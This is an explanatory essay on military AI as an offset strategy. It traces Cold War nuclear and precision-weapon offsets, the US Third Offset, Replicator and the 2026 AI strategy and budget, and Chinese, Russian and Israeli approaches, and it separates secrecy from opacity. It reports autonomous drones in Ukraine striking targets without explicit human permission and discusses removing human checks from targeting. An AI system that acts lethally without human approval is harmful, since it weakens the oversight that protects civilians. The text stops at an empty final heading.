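# Military AI as an offset strategy, and the secrecy around what states have built

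## What are offset strategies, and what does opacity mean here?

An offset strategy counters a rival's military strength with a different kind of advantage instead of matching it unit for unit. A country outnumbered three to one in tanks, for example, can look for a way to make the enemy's tanks matter less rather than build more of its own. American officials did this twice during the Cold War, first with nuclear weapons and later with precision-guided conventional ones, and in 2014 they began to look to artificial intelligence (AI) for a third offset. Other states are also bringing AI into their forces, and most disclose little about what it can do.

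*Beyond the Third Offset* (Hasik, 2018) adds an economic test, which is whether an offset imposes such high costs on adversaries that they decide not to become actual enemies. In an explainer from Ashton Carter's time as secretary, the Defense Department described offsets as part of a long peacetime competition between defence establishments, aimed at deterring conventional war. The department also insisted that technology is only part of an offset, since new weapons need new organisations and new ways of fighting.

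### Nuclear weapons against Soviet divisions

In *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence* (Manea, 2018), Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense until 2017 and the main promoter of the third offset, traces offset thinking to the Second World War. American planners estimated that they needed more than 200 infantry divisions. They settled for 90 to keep workers in the factories, and relied on air power to make up the difference. The plan nearly failed in 1944, when the Army ran out of infantry during the Battle of the Bulge and rushed untrained men to the front.

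President Eisenhower inherited a worse ratio in 1953. According to the journalist Peter Grier, the CIA estimated at the time that the Soviet Union had about 175 divisions for the European front and another 125 in reserve that it could deploy within a month. The United States had 29 active Army and Marine divisions and about seven in reserve. By Work's account, when Eisenhower asked how many divisions it would take to deter an invasion of Europe, the answer was again about 90, and neither voters nor the budget would have supported a peacetime army of that size.

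The United States did have a lead in nuclear weapons. Grier counts 841 American warheads at the end of 1952 against an estimated 120 Soviet ones, and American jet bombers could fly from allied bases around the Soviet perimeter. Eisenhower's "New Look" policy of October 1953 used this lead to threaten that the United States might answer a conventional attack with nuclear strikes at a time and place of its own choosing. The policy meant less emphasis on balanced conventional forces, according to the declassified official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1986). Defence spending fell from almost 14 percent of GDP in 1953 to 9.7 percent in 1956, though the end of the Korean War surely explains some of the drop.

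The policy paper directed that in a war the United States would treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, reported that the State and Defense Departments disagreed about what the sentence meant. State read it as permission to plan, and held that the president would still have to decide each case individually. So a Soviet analyst trying to work out how firm the threat was faced a question that American officials had not settled among themselves.

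The Soviet Union responded by building the same weapons. It tested a thermonuclear device in 1953 and launched an intercontinental missile in 1957. In Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, the Soviet total rises from 200 warheads in 1955 to 19,235 in 1975, and the American total from 2,422 to 27,519. According to *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, a history of Soviet military thought, Soviet planners also spread their forces in successive waves, or echelons, far behind the front, so that a nuclear strike could not catch them massed. Once an offensive began, the echelons would close up against NATO's lines, too near for NATO to use tactical nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, senior American officers were asking whether any president would accept the loss of Chicago to defend Berlin.

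### Precision weapons against the same numbers

By the mid-1970s, the nuclear threat had lost much of its credibility and the old imbalance remained. Perry, who headed weapons development at the Pentagon from 1977, recalled in *Perry on Precision Strike* (1997) that the Warsaw Pact had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armoured personnel carriers. He called the offset "no great leap of brilliance" but the only option left. Defense Secretary Harold Brown called it "the Offset Strategy". Work and others later named it the "Second" because they counted the New Look as the first.

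Perry's answer had three parts: precision weapons, stealth aircraft to deliver them, and reconnaissance systems to find the targets. A test programme called Assault Breaker shows how these parts fit together. An airborne radar picks out vehicles moving far behind the front. A command network turns the radar data into target locations and passes them to a missile unit. The missile flies to the column and releases small munitions that steer themselves to individual tanks. This last step was new. Work points out that British commanders in 1940 also knew from radar where the enemy was, but their pilots still had to fly close and shoot unguided guns. Guided weapons were in principle as accurate at long range as at short. Grant (2016) cites an early demonstration from Vietnam, where in 1972 American aircraft destroyed the Thanh Hoa Bridge with laser-guided bombs after 871 failed attacks.

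The purpose was to break up the Soviet rear echelons before they reached the front, and to do it without nuclear weapons. The US Army wrote a new doctrine, AirLand Battle, around the idea, and NATO adopted a related plan called Follow-on Forces Attack.

Soviet officers understood what was happening very early, in some respects before the Americans did. Their military journals followed the Western work closely from the late 1970s, and by 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, had concluded that precise conventional weapons could produce battlefield effects approaching those of nuclear ones. His staff developed a Soviet counterpart and rehearsed it in large exercises between 1981 and 1984, but never fielded it in full. Ogarkov quarrelled with the defence minister and lost his post in September 1984, and the economy could not supply the equipment. Computers were a particular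 weakness. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023) describes how the Soviet Union bought and stole the technology instead of creating it, while an American-led coalition maintained an embargo.

Claims about what the Second Offset achieved need care. Work believes that it helped to end the Cold War "in no small way", and Grant credits it with a part in the dissolution of the Soviet Union. Perry, who ran the programme, was more modest and noted that nobody ever tested it against the Soviet forces it was meant for. It was tested in 1991 against Iraq, whose army had Soviet equipment but no advantage in numbers. The Soviet record supports the narrower claim that the General Staff felt outclassed, but it does not show that the state fell for that reason. It is hard to establish what caused even the smaller Soviet reactions. Soviet planners of the period intended to push armoured formations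 deep into NATO's rear at the start of a war. Work explains this as an answer to NATO's nuclear weapons, while *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* explains it as a way to escape AirLand Battle.

The advantage also faded as Russia and China built their own precision-strike networks after 1991. By 2018, Work judged that both had reached rough parity with the United States near their own borders.

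### What military AI includes

Military AI means machine-learning and autonomous systems that armed forces use for intelligence, planning, targeting, weapons, cyber operations or logistics. In machine learning, software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An autonomous system carries out part of its task without a person directing each step.

Early American projects covered intelligence analysis, decision support and cyber operations. A Pentagon team that Work set up built software to sort through drone surveillance video, because there was far more of it than analysts could watch. The Defense Department's research agency worked on software to help the crews of EA-18G electronic-warfare aircraft deal with an unknown radar signal during the flight. Previously, they had to take the recording back to base. The department also wanted learning systems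 to warn of cyberattacks that unfold faster than people can react.

Autonomous weapons are the most contested category. Work told Manea that the United States meant to keep people involved in most decisions but would delegate some to machines. One of his examples was missile defence, where an incoming salvo leaves little time to deliberate. Perdix, a reconnaissance project, demonstrated about a hundred small networked drones coordinating their own flight. Hasik notes that such swarms might eventually take on more lethal missions.

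Most of this is software, and much of it comes from companies whose main customers are not armed forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017), the United States produced its offsets by leading the world in research and development during the Cold War, but commercial industry, which is global, has since taken the lead. Hasik thought in 2018 that Alphabet, Uber or Ford might well build a reliable self-driving truck before any defence contractor did. Rivals can buy from the same market, which was much less true of stealth technology.

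### Terms for rivalry and restraint

In an arms race, two or more states build up their forces largely in response to each other. The usual example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. HMS *Dreadnought* (1906) made all other battleships outdated, including Britain's own, so German planners were tempted to try to catch up.

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and arm in response, even if nobody wants a war. NATO's Follow-on Forces Attack was a defensive plan, while the American doctrine included ground offensives. Soviet staff officers gave little weight to the difference, because weapons that can halt an invasion by striking deep in the enemy's rear can also prepare the way for one.

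*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear force. Both parts of this definition depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that is sure of this ability can wait in a crisis, while one that doubts it has a reason to build more weapons or to plan on launching as soon as its sensors indicate an attack.

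To retaliate, a state must also learn of the attack and get an order to its forces. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Su and colleagues find that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, whereas the American definition includes the wider infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and directing forces. AI could be used for several of these functions, including early warning.

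States have two broad ways to restrain such rivalries: arms control and confidence-building measures (CBMs). Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, for instance, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Such limits usually need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply, and in 1987 the parties agreed to inspections. A CBM is a usually voluntary step, such as advance notice of an exercise, that makes misunderstanding less likely without limiting the weapons themselves. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, for example, gave their leaders a quick way to ask each other what was happening.

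### Secrecy, opacity and the black box

Suppose an army has software that searches drone video for mobile missile launchers and gives officers a ranked list of targets. The government has classified the programme, and no foreign government knows it exists. This is secrecy, a state's deliberate concealment of something, and officials could end it at any time.

Now suppose a newspaper reports on the software. Foreign governments know it exists, but they cannot tell how many missile launchers it finds, how often it mistakes fuel lorries for launchers, or which units have it. Opacity means that other states cannot tell what military AI a state has, how well it works or where its forces use it. Secrecy is one cause, but opacity can exist without anyone hiding anything. For example, the army may never have tested its software against a camouflaged enemy in bad weather, in which case the army itself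 does not know how accurate the software is in those conditions.

The third difficulty affects the operators. The software puts a certain lorry at the top of the list, and the people who run it cannot explain why, even with full access to the model and its training data. Su and colleagues describe this as the black-box problem, the difficulty of understanding how an AI model reaches a decision and how the input data influence it. The owner would have this problem even if there were no rival state.

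Each of these can occur without the others. A model that anyone can download may still be a black box. A government can also classify a simple program that its engineers understand completely. The remedies differ too. Announcing the software ends the secrecy about its existence but does little to reduce opacity unless foreigners also get credible evidence of its performance. Neither step helps an operator who wants to know why the lorry came first. The problems are still connected, because a government that cannot explain its software's errors will struggle to assure a rival that the software will work properly in a crisis, even if it is willing to be honest.

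Writers on the subject often use "opacity" in two of these senses. Su and colleagues call the structure of NC3 systems "opaque" because it is hard to see from outside, and a page later they use "opacity" for AI systems whose outputs are hard to interpret. More inspectors might help outsiders see how NC3 systems are structured, but they would not make an AI system's outputs easier to interpret.

Opacity also depends on who is looking. In 1954 the Soviet Union displayed a jet bomber, the M-4 Bison, at Moscow's May Day parade. Grier writes that it burned too much fuel to be of much strategic use and that only a few entered service. Fears of Soviet superiority were nevertheless common in American politics, and they grew after the missile and satellite launches of 1957. Eisenhower knew from secret U-2 spy photographs that much of the alarm had no basis, but he could not say so without revealing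 the flights. The photographs were informative because bombers and missile sites are large enough to count from the air. An analyst can learn almost nothing from a photograph of a drone about how well its software recognises a target, and the owner can change that software overnight.

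## Why do states treat AI as an offset?

The United States usually fights its wars far from home. To deter an attack on an ally in Europe or East Asia, it has to convince the attacker that American forces could cross an ocean and keep fighting once they arrived. By 2014, Pentagon officials feared that Chinese and Russian missiles, sensors and air defences were making this harder to believe. They took about a year to settle on AI as their proposed remedy.

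### The argument behind the Third Offset

Robert Work said in a January 2015 speech that while the United States fought for 13 years in Iraq and Afghanistan, its rivals studied how its forces operated and looked for weaknesses (Work and Palomeros, *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, 2015). They then built weapons to exploit those weaknesses, including anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles, long-range strike missiles, jamming equipment and anti-satellite weapons. Some also stole American research and went straight to development.

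Defence planners call the result the anti-access and area-denial problem. Long-range missiles can stop an outside force from reaching the region (anti-access), and a force that does get in faces an opponent with equally advanced weapons (area denial). In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), Work added that American forces would have to cope with both while under cyber and electronic attack. He pointed to Syria, where Russia was firing missiles from ships, submarines and bombers. He also said Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that switching on a radio drew concentrated artillery fire within minutes.

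Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel had announced the search for an answer on 15 November 2014. He listed robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing such as 3-D printing, according to Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches ‘Offset Strategy’* (2014). He did not name AI. The investments Work described two months later included electromagnetic guns, lasers and sea mines, so the Third Offset was still a broad search for any technology that might help.

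By December 2015, after 18 months of studies, Work had put AI and autonomy at the centre of the offset strategy. The choice of AI was essentially a bet on where commercial technology was going. He said that members of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, believed AI had reached an inflection point, "even though we are unable to scientifically prove it". He also cited a bank's forecast that smart machines would perform 45 percent of manufacturing tasks by 2025, which is a weak guide to what they would do in a war.

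Work wanted to put AI into the "battle network" first, meaning linked sensors, command posts and weapons like those Assault Breaker had tried out. In September 2016 he told an audience that this would "help restore the margin of operational superiority", according to *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016). He did not expect a long monopoly. For the 2017 budget he expected $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations, with larger sums only if the ideas worked.

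### From Replicator to the 2027 budget

According to *Strategic Competition for Emerging Military Technologies* (Raska, 2020), the first Trump administration dropped the name "Third Offset" but arguably kept its programmes and priorities. The reasoning returned to public view in August 2023, when Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator programme. She wanted to overcome China's biggest advantage, "which is mass: more ships, more missiles, more people" (The Japan Times, 2023).

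Replicator aimed to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, by August 2025. The systems had to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that a commander could afford to lose them. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) gives self-piloting ships and uncrewed aircraft as examples. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks asked for no new money in the 2024 budget and planned to speed up existing programmes instead. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024) records that in November 2024 she added a second group of air and maritime systems, along with software to make the other systems more autonomous and resilient.

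Replicator fits the definition of an offset a little awkwardly. Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* quotes Hicks proposing to counter Chinese mass "with mass of our own", which sounds like the matching that offsets are supposed to avoid. It was still an offset because the United States would build large numbers of much cheaper autonomous systems, without needing a crew for each one, rather than try to build as many crewed ships as China.

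The programme struggled to meet its fielding targets. According to the trade publication DroneXL (2026), the Pentagon moved it to Special Operations Command in late 2025, where it became the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG. The group tests drones and the software that coordinates them, and gives companies feedback during development.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the second Trump administration calls the Department of War. The strategy orders the military to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). The department's summary, *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*, lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects", whose aims include AI-powered swarms, software agents for managing battles, a faster route from intelligence to new weapons, and access to generative AI models for the department's staff.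 Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* reports that the strategy also sets a "30-day AI Model Parity" requirement, so the department now measures its progress against commercial AI in weeks.

Robert Work had started from the premise that the American lead was slipping away. The 2026 memorandum, by contrast, says the United States must "build on its lead over our adversaries", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) lists the "asymmetric advantages" in which the department wants to invest: computing power, model innovation, entrepreneurship, capital markets and data from past operations. The strategy would build on these American strengths whether or not they made up for a particular weakness. Replicator was closer to an offset in the original sense, because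 it was meant to counter a specific Chinese advantage that was named at the time.

The Pentagon sought funding for these plans in its fiscal year 2027 budget request, published in April 2026. It asked Congress for $1.5 trillion, of which $350 billion would have to pass through a special budget procedure called reconciliation. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the request included $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics". Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives $54.6 billion for DAWG alone, and $75 billion for all drones and the means of countering them.

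DAWG had received $225.9 million the year before, so on paper its budget would grow about 240-fold. Actual spending on drones would grow by much less, because some of this money would previously have appeared under other headings. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" all unmanned efforts for the first time, including procurement, maintenance and training. The published figures do not show how much of the increase comes from this consolidation. Still, the request for more than $50 billion goes well beyond Replicator's plan to use existing funds.

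### Cheap mass, and the cost of stopping it

The simplest way for AI to offset a rival's larger forces is to make weapons cheap enough for a state to buy many of its own. An aircraft without a crew needs no cockpit, life support or armour, so engineers can make the rest of it smaller and cheaper too.

An uncrewed aircraft flown by remote control still needs people on the ground and a radio link that the enemy can jam. If software on board can navigate and recognise targets, the aircraft needs fewer operators and can continue its mission when the link fails. A commander can then launch hundreds and accept that many will be lost.

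The defender has to pay to stop attack drones. Analysts measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's spending divided by the attacker's. In an invented example, a drone costs $40,000, an interceptor missile costs $1 million, and the defender fires two interceptors at each drone to be safe. An attack by 100 drones costs $4 million, and stopping it takes 200 interceptors, which cost $200 million. The ratio is 50 to 1 in the attacker's favour.

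The defender's main problem may be a shortage of interceptors rather than money. If it has only 150 in range and fires two at each drone, it can engage 75 drones out of a hundred, and the other 25 get through. More interceptors take time to build, and the attacker can send another hundred drones in the meantime.

The ratio is a limited guide to policy. A navy that fires $2 million worth of missiles at a $40,000 drone to save a $2 billion ship has spent its money sensibly. The ratio also depends heavily on what the defender uses. If interceptors cost $20,000 each, firing two would cost the same as the drone, and the attacker would have no cost advantage. This is presumably one reason the Pentagon's $75 billion request covers counter-drone technology as well as drones.

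This price advantage doesn't depend on AI, since a cheap drone that flies to fixed coordinates has it too. AI changes the result if it lets the drone find a moving target or keep going under jamming, because more of the hundred drones will then do damage. But better sensors and processors could also raise the drone's price, which would reduce the advantage.

### Speed, people and data

A second use of AI is to shorten the time between seeing a target and acting on it. Suppose a missile launcher stops for ten minutes, fires and drives away. An army that needs fifteen minutes to pass the sighting to headquarters, choose a weapon and shoot will hit an empty field. If software cuts the delay to five minutes, the same sensors and weapons can destroy the launcher.

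Work gave a more elaborate example in 2015. A ship fires seven missiles at a group of enemy ships. One flies high and monitors how the ships defend themselves. It detects a countermeasure that is not in its library and sends this information over the network. A learning system proposes a response, the mission commander approves an adjustment, and new software goes into the next seven missiles. The side that learns faster gets more out of each salvo. Work admitted there was "a lot of skepticism" inside the Pentagon about whether anyone could perfect and protect such a network.

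His favourite evidence that people and computers work well together was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat a field of grandmasters and machines. The analogy to war is not very strong, because chess players can see the whole board and the rules never change, while an army has to act on partial information that the enemy is trying to falsify.

In a later book chapter, *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Work wrote that the planners expected AI to make mistakes, as people do. They claimed that machines would improve performance if they decided faster than humans and did no worse. A system that is faster but slightly less accurate would not meet that condition. It might still help in missile defence, where a late decision is worthless, but it might do great harm when used to judge whether a group of vehicles is a military convoy.

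AI could also replace people who are expensive or hard to recruit. According to Work, an active-duty American service member costs well over $100,000 a year on average, and personnel costs consistently rise faster than inflation. If each of 1,000 drones needed two operators, the operators would cost at least $200 million a year. If one operator could supervise 20 drones, 50 operators would be enough and would cost about $5 million a year. These staffing ratios are illustrative, and both totals leave out the people who launch, repair and transport the drones. Work also expected combat between two sides with accurate missiles to be so deadly that commanders would want to send machines first.

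AI can also help sort information. In 2014, the military relied on rooms full of young enlisted personnel who watched screens "until their eyes glaze over", as Breaking Defense put it. Software can sort the images first and pass the interesting ones to an analyst. Project Maven, the software from Work's team, does this with drone video, and an intelligence agency programme called Coherence Out of Chaos was meant to do the same with satellite data. Work's advisers thought similar software might have picked up patterns in many small signals and given warning of operations like Russia's in Crimea in 2014, where soldiers appeared without insignia.

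Suppose satellites photograph 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers and the rest are lorries. Software that recognises 95 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of lorries will flag 19 launchers and about 100 lorries. An analyst then has to check 119 images instead of 10,000. But more than four out of five flagged vehicles are not launchers, even though the error rates look low. If an army skipped the human check in order to act faster, most of its targets would be lorries. So it cannot simply add the gains from speed to the gains from sorting data.

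### China and intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentized warfare" for warfare in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons throughout the force. It is the latest of three stages. The first, mechanisation, gave armies engines, armour and aircraft. The second, "informatization", connected these with sensors and computer networks. In the third, AI also interprets the information and helps decide what to do with it. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) started the first two stages late and, as Raska describes, spent years trying to mechanise and informatize at the same time.

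In 2016, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University argued that falling behind in intelligentization was more dangerous than falling behind in mechanisation or informatization. A latecomer can catch up in mechanisation by buying newer equipment. Informatization takes longer because networks need time and scale, but it can also be done gradually. A country that misses its chance at intelligentization "may never catch up, because war may not give you time to catch up".

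Hu's argument appears in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, which examines how Chinese experts write about the subject. The researchers searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and found 140 from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 characters. They reviewed each article and used software to count words and identify which appeared next to "USA". Most of the writers were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics.

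Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and its name appears in this literature more often than the names of all other countries combined. The earliest article, from 1988, was already about American decision-support software, and it included a call for China to have "some sense of urgency". Few articles followed until 2015, when the number began to rise quickly.

The writers treat the United States as both a rival and a model, and closely follow its strategies, projects and even terminology. Most of them describe China as behind and write about narrowing the gap rather than overtaking. In Washington, by contrast, politicians and journalists often warn that China has won or is about to win. The writers' view also differs somewhat from Work's chapter, in which the PLA sees AI as a potential way to surpass the American military. Work's account and theirs could both be true if his describes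 a long-term aim and theirs describes China's starting position.

A few authors dissent. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of what AI can do would bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Such caution is rare in the sample, partly because the researchers chose articles with "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and people who write those are usually enthusiasts, as the study acknowledges. Many also work for institutes and companies that would benefit from a larger programme, which gives them a reason to stress how far behind China is. The articles are all public and do not state the PLA's official position, and a count of the words in them cannot show how the writers' interests affected Chinese leaders' decisions.

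The Chinese government's plans give AI a military role. The New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 calls for AI to support command and decision-making, war-gaming and defence equipment. That January, China had set up a commission under Xi Jinping to direct "military-civil fusion", which channels civilian technology into the armed forces. In an essay for the American Foreign Policy Council, the analysts Samuel Bendett and Elsa Kania describe some early results. The internet company Baidu formed a joint laboratory with a state-owned defence conglomerate to apply AI to military command systems, and the PLA Air Force organised a contest for autonomous drone swarms that was open to universities, private companies and hobbyists.

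China also pursues offsets that have little to do with AI. With a ballistic missile that can hit an aircraft carrier, China does not need to match the American carrier fleet. Raska calls such an advantage "niche" because it is useful in a particular regional conflict but does not make the PLA superior in general. Chinese planners see AI as an addition to weapons that already threaten American access to the region.

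### Russia and Israel

Russia has a smaller economy than its main rivals and cannot afford to copy everything they do. Its planners therefore favour an asymmetric response, which answers an opponent's strength with something different and preferably cheaper. Raska describes their main reply to the American programme as "countering the Third Offset Strategy with the First Offset Strategy". Russia would rely on nuclear weapons to cancel any advantage the United States gained in conventional war, much as Eisenhower relied on them against Soviet divisions. Russian leaders regard these weapons as good value. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based intercontinental missiles, accounted for only about 5 percent of defence spending.

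AI has a smaller place in this strategy. Raska finds that Russia also started its own narrower and smaller versions of American projects. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, nevertheless said in 2015 or shortly before that Russia might soon create a fully robotic unit capable of independent military operations. In 2018, Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu called on civilian and military designers to work together on AI to counter threats to Russia's "technological and economic security". His reason concerned dependence on foreign technology at least as much as winning battles.

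Work used the Gerasimov quotation to predict that authoritarian governments would prefer full automation, because they do not trust their own soldiers. He noted that the Soviet Union had planned to automate its precision-strike system completely. His prediction rests on a guess about motives, and Russia's official position at the time did not support it. According to Bendett and Kania, Russia called for a human in the decision-making loop, although it opposed international rules restricting what states may build.

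AI appeals to small countries because they can never win a contest of numbers. Israel, with about ten million people, depends heavily on reservists who have civilian jobs. Its Iron Dome system had already automated part of air defence by 2015. The software predicts where each incoming rocket will land and holds fire if the rocket would hit empty ground. In the earlier example, the defender had 150 interceptors but needed 200 to fire two at each of 100 incoming weapons. If the software predicted that 40 of those weapons would fall in open fields, the defender would need only 120. The method works better against unguided rockets, which often miss, than against drones that steer towards a target.

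Iron Dome more clearly saves ammunition and time than it reduces the need for soldiers, because extra staff would not help much with a decision that has to be made in seconds. Still, Israel shows that a small country can be ahead in the practical use of military AI. Cai and Wei, two of the Chinese writers in the 140-article study, argued in 2017 that China lagged behind Israel, Russia and the United States in applying it.

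### Offsetting the offset

The United States developed the Third Offset partly in response to Chinese missiles, many of which China had built in response to American power projection. China then developed its AI programme partly in response to the Third Offset. Wang Li, who worked for a state-owned Chinese defence electronics company, wrote in 2017 that the Americans had released the strategy to "widen the gap with potential opponents", and concluded that China "urgently needs to catch up".

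The Third Offset probably made China's 2017 plan more urgent and more military, though China might well have adopted something similar without it. Chinese interest rose soon after Hagel's speech, and the plan followed two White House reports on AI from 2016, which some analysts think it resembles in both aims and details. But *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* gives almost equal weight to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Se-dol in 2016. The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo's military potential. Some Chinese AI initiatives also began before 2016.

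Bendett and Kania claim more broadly that the Third Offset gave China and Russia an "impetus and inspiration" to "offset the offset". But Russia set up its counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in October 2012, two years before Hagel spoke. That move imitated an American institution, but it could not have been a reaction to the Third Offset.

As part of the offset effort, the Pentagon opened the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental to bring commercial technology into the military more quickly. In March 2018, China launched a "rapid response small group" in Shenzhen to do much the same, with AI among its priorities. Bendett and Kania describe the group as an adaptation of the American model.

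Officials in Washington used Chinese and Russian activity in the same way. Work said in 2015 that China was "investing heavily in robotics and autonomy", and he quoted Gerasimov to show that the competition had already begun. He also expected other countries to follow the American example. "If people are chasing our exhaust, that's okay with me," he said, as long as the United States stayed in front.

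## Does AI give a lasting advantage, and is the competition an arms race?

James Hasik, a professor at the National Defense University, doubted that the United States could keep its lead in AI. Hasik argued in 2018 that a real offset would mean investing where the United States excelled and China "did not, and could not". Stealth aircraft had met that condition for decades, but AI did not obviously meet it, given its commercial origins.

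Hasik also asked whether AI counters the main advantages China and Russia have, which are numbers and closeness to the likely battlefield. Drone swarms launched from long-range aircraft might make up for having fewer missiles or tanks. But they would not solve the problem of distance unless the United States kept fleets of robots permanently on watch in Eastern Europe and the western Pacific. Faster decisions would help a ship under missile attack, but it would still run out of interceptors.

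AI could help China more than the United States. American forces fighting overseas rely on ports, large airbases, aircraft carriers and huge stocks of supplies, which are concentrated targets. If both sides use AI to make precision weapons better at hitting such targets, the side that has to cross an ocean loses more. In that case, Hasik wrote, "it could be the Chinese who wind up offsetting the Americans". His argument assumes that AI helps missiles more than it helps the defences against them, an assumption nobody has tested in a war between two advanced forces.

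Work conceded much of this. *Pentagon Wants Artificial Intelligence to Defeat Enemy Networks* (2016) quotes him predicting "a world of fast-followers", because every competitor would have access to commercial research. He told NDU Press (2017) that the Pentagon could not add autonomy once and expect it to be "great for 40 years". He wanted the military to keep innovating, so the Third Offset would be a series of short leads. In Defense & Aerospace Report's *CNAS’ Work on China’s Strategy to Offset US Military Advantages* (2018), he went further and concluded that China was already running a deliberate offset programme against the United States.

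Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, warned on the blog Duck of Minerva in 2015 that the American fear of losing its edge was "a self-fulfilling prophecy". She argued that the more the United States pursued this offset, the more all sides would gain from it, because stronger AI, unlike a thermonuclear warhead, doesn't require hard-to-get materials.

Later events in the AI industry support her. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes what happened after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models do extra computation on a problem before they answer. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors now knew the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic said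 three Chinese companies had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose.

### What rivals cannot download

A copied model is only one part of a military system. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that states also need the organisational capacity to turn a general-purpose technology into military power. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Project Maven video software.

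CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how Maven works. Image-recognition models find possible targets in live drone or satellite feeds and mark them with a yellow box. The user selects one, and the system ranks the available aircraft or missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Officers previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. By 2024, the version used in the Middle East drew on 179 data sources.

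Project Maven was slow to build. It began in 2017, Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. The Pentagon did not decide to give the system its own permanent place in the budget until March 2026. Compared with those nine years, a rival that gets an equally good model four months late loses very little time. This supports the view of Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), who told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" over which organisation can put AI to use.

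Some inputs are also hard to copy. Engineers trained Maven's models for Somalia on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026). No rival can buy this footage, but it is probably of little use for training a model to recognize camouflaged Chinese missile launchers. Computing power is a more general advantage. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in the machines that print advanced chips have lasted for decades, because such leads depend on factories and on skills that engineers do not write down. They add that o1 moved part of the contest from chips to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate on their own.

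The leader also has difficulty organising for AI. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the wider command network that includes Maven. The auditors also found duplicated work and restrictive data rules. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British think tank RUSI, describes similar trouble with combining data.

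Private suppliers create another weakness. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a state can't both get the most out of private experts and fully control them. Loosely controlled companies innovate faster but may let the technology spread to rivals, while strict rules reduce the expertise the state wanted. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "Supply Chain Risk" after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's Claude was then the only large language model in Maven, and a senior official admitted that replacing it would take a lot of work.

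The United States may well have an organisational lead, but it has to keep renewing that lead, and its own actions can damage it even if China does nothing.

### Ukraine, where both sides have it

Neither side in the war in Ukraine has exclusive use of AI. Arbel and Tokson write that both Russia and Ukraine deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. They give no figures for how often these drones choose the correct target or what share of all drones they make up.

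Such software helps against jamming, but both armies have also adopted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The cable limits range and can snag, but it solves much the same problem without AI. Drones have clearly changed the war, but it is much harder to say how much of that change is due to AI, because cheap airframes, explosives and thousands of trained pilots would have had a large effect anyway.

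### Iran, where one side had far more

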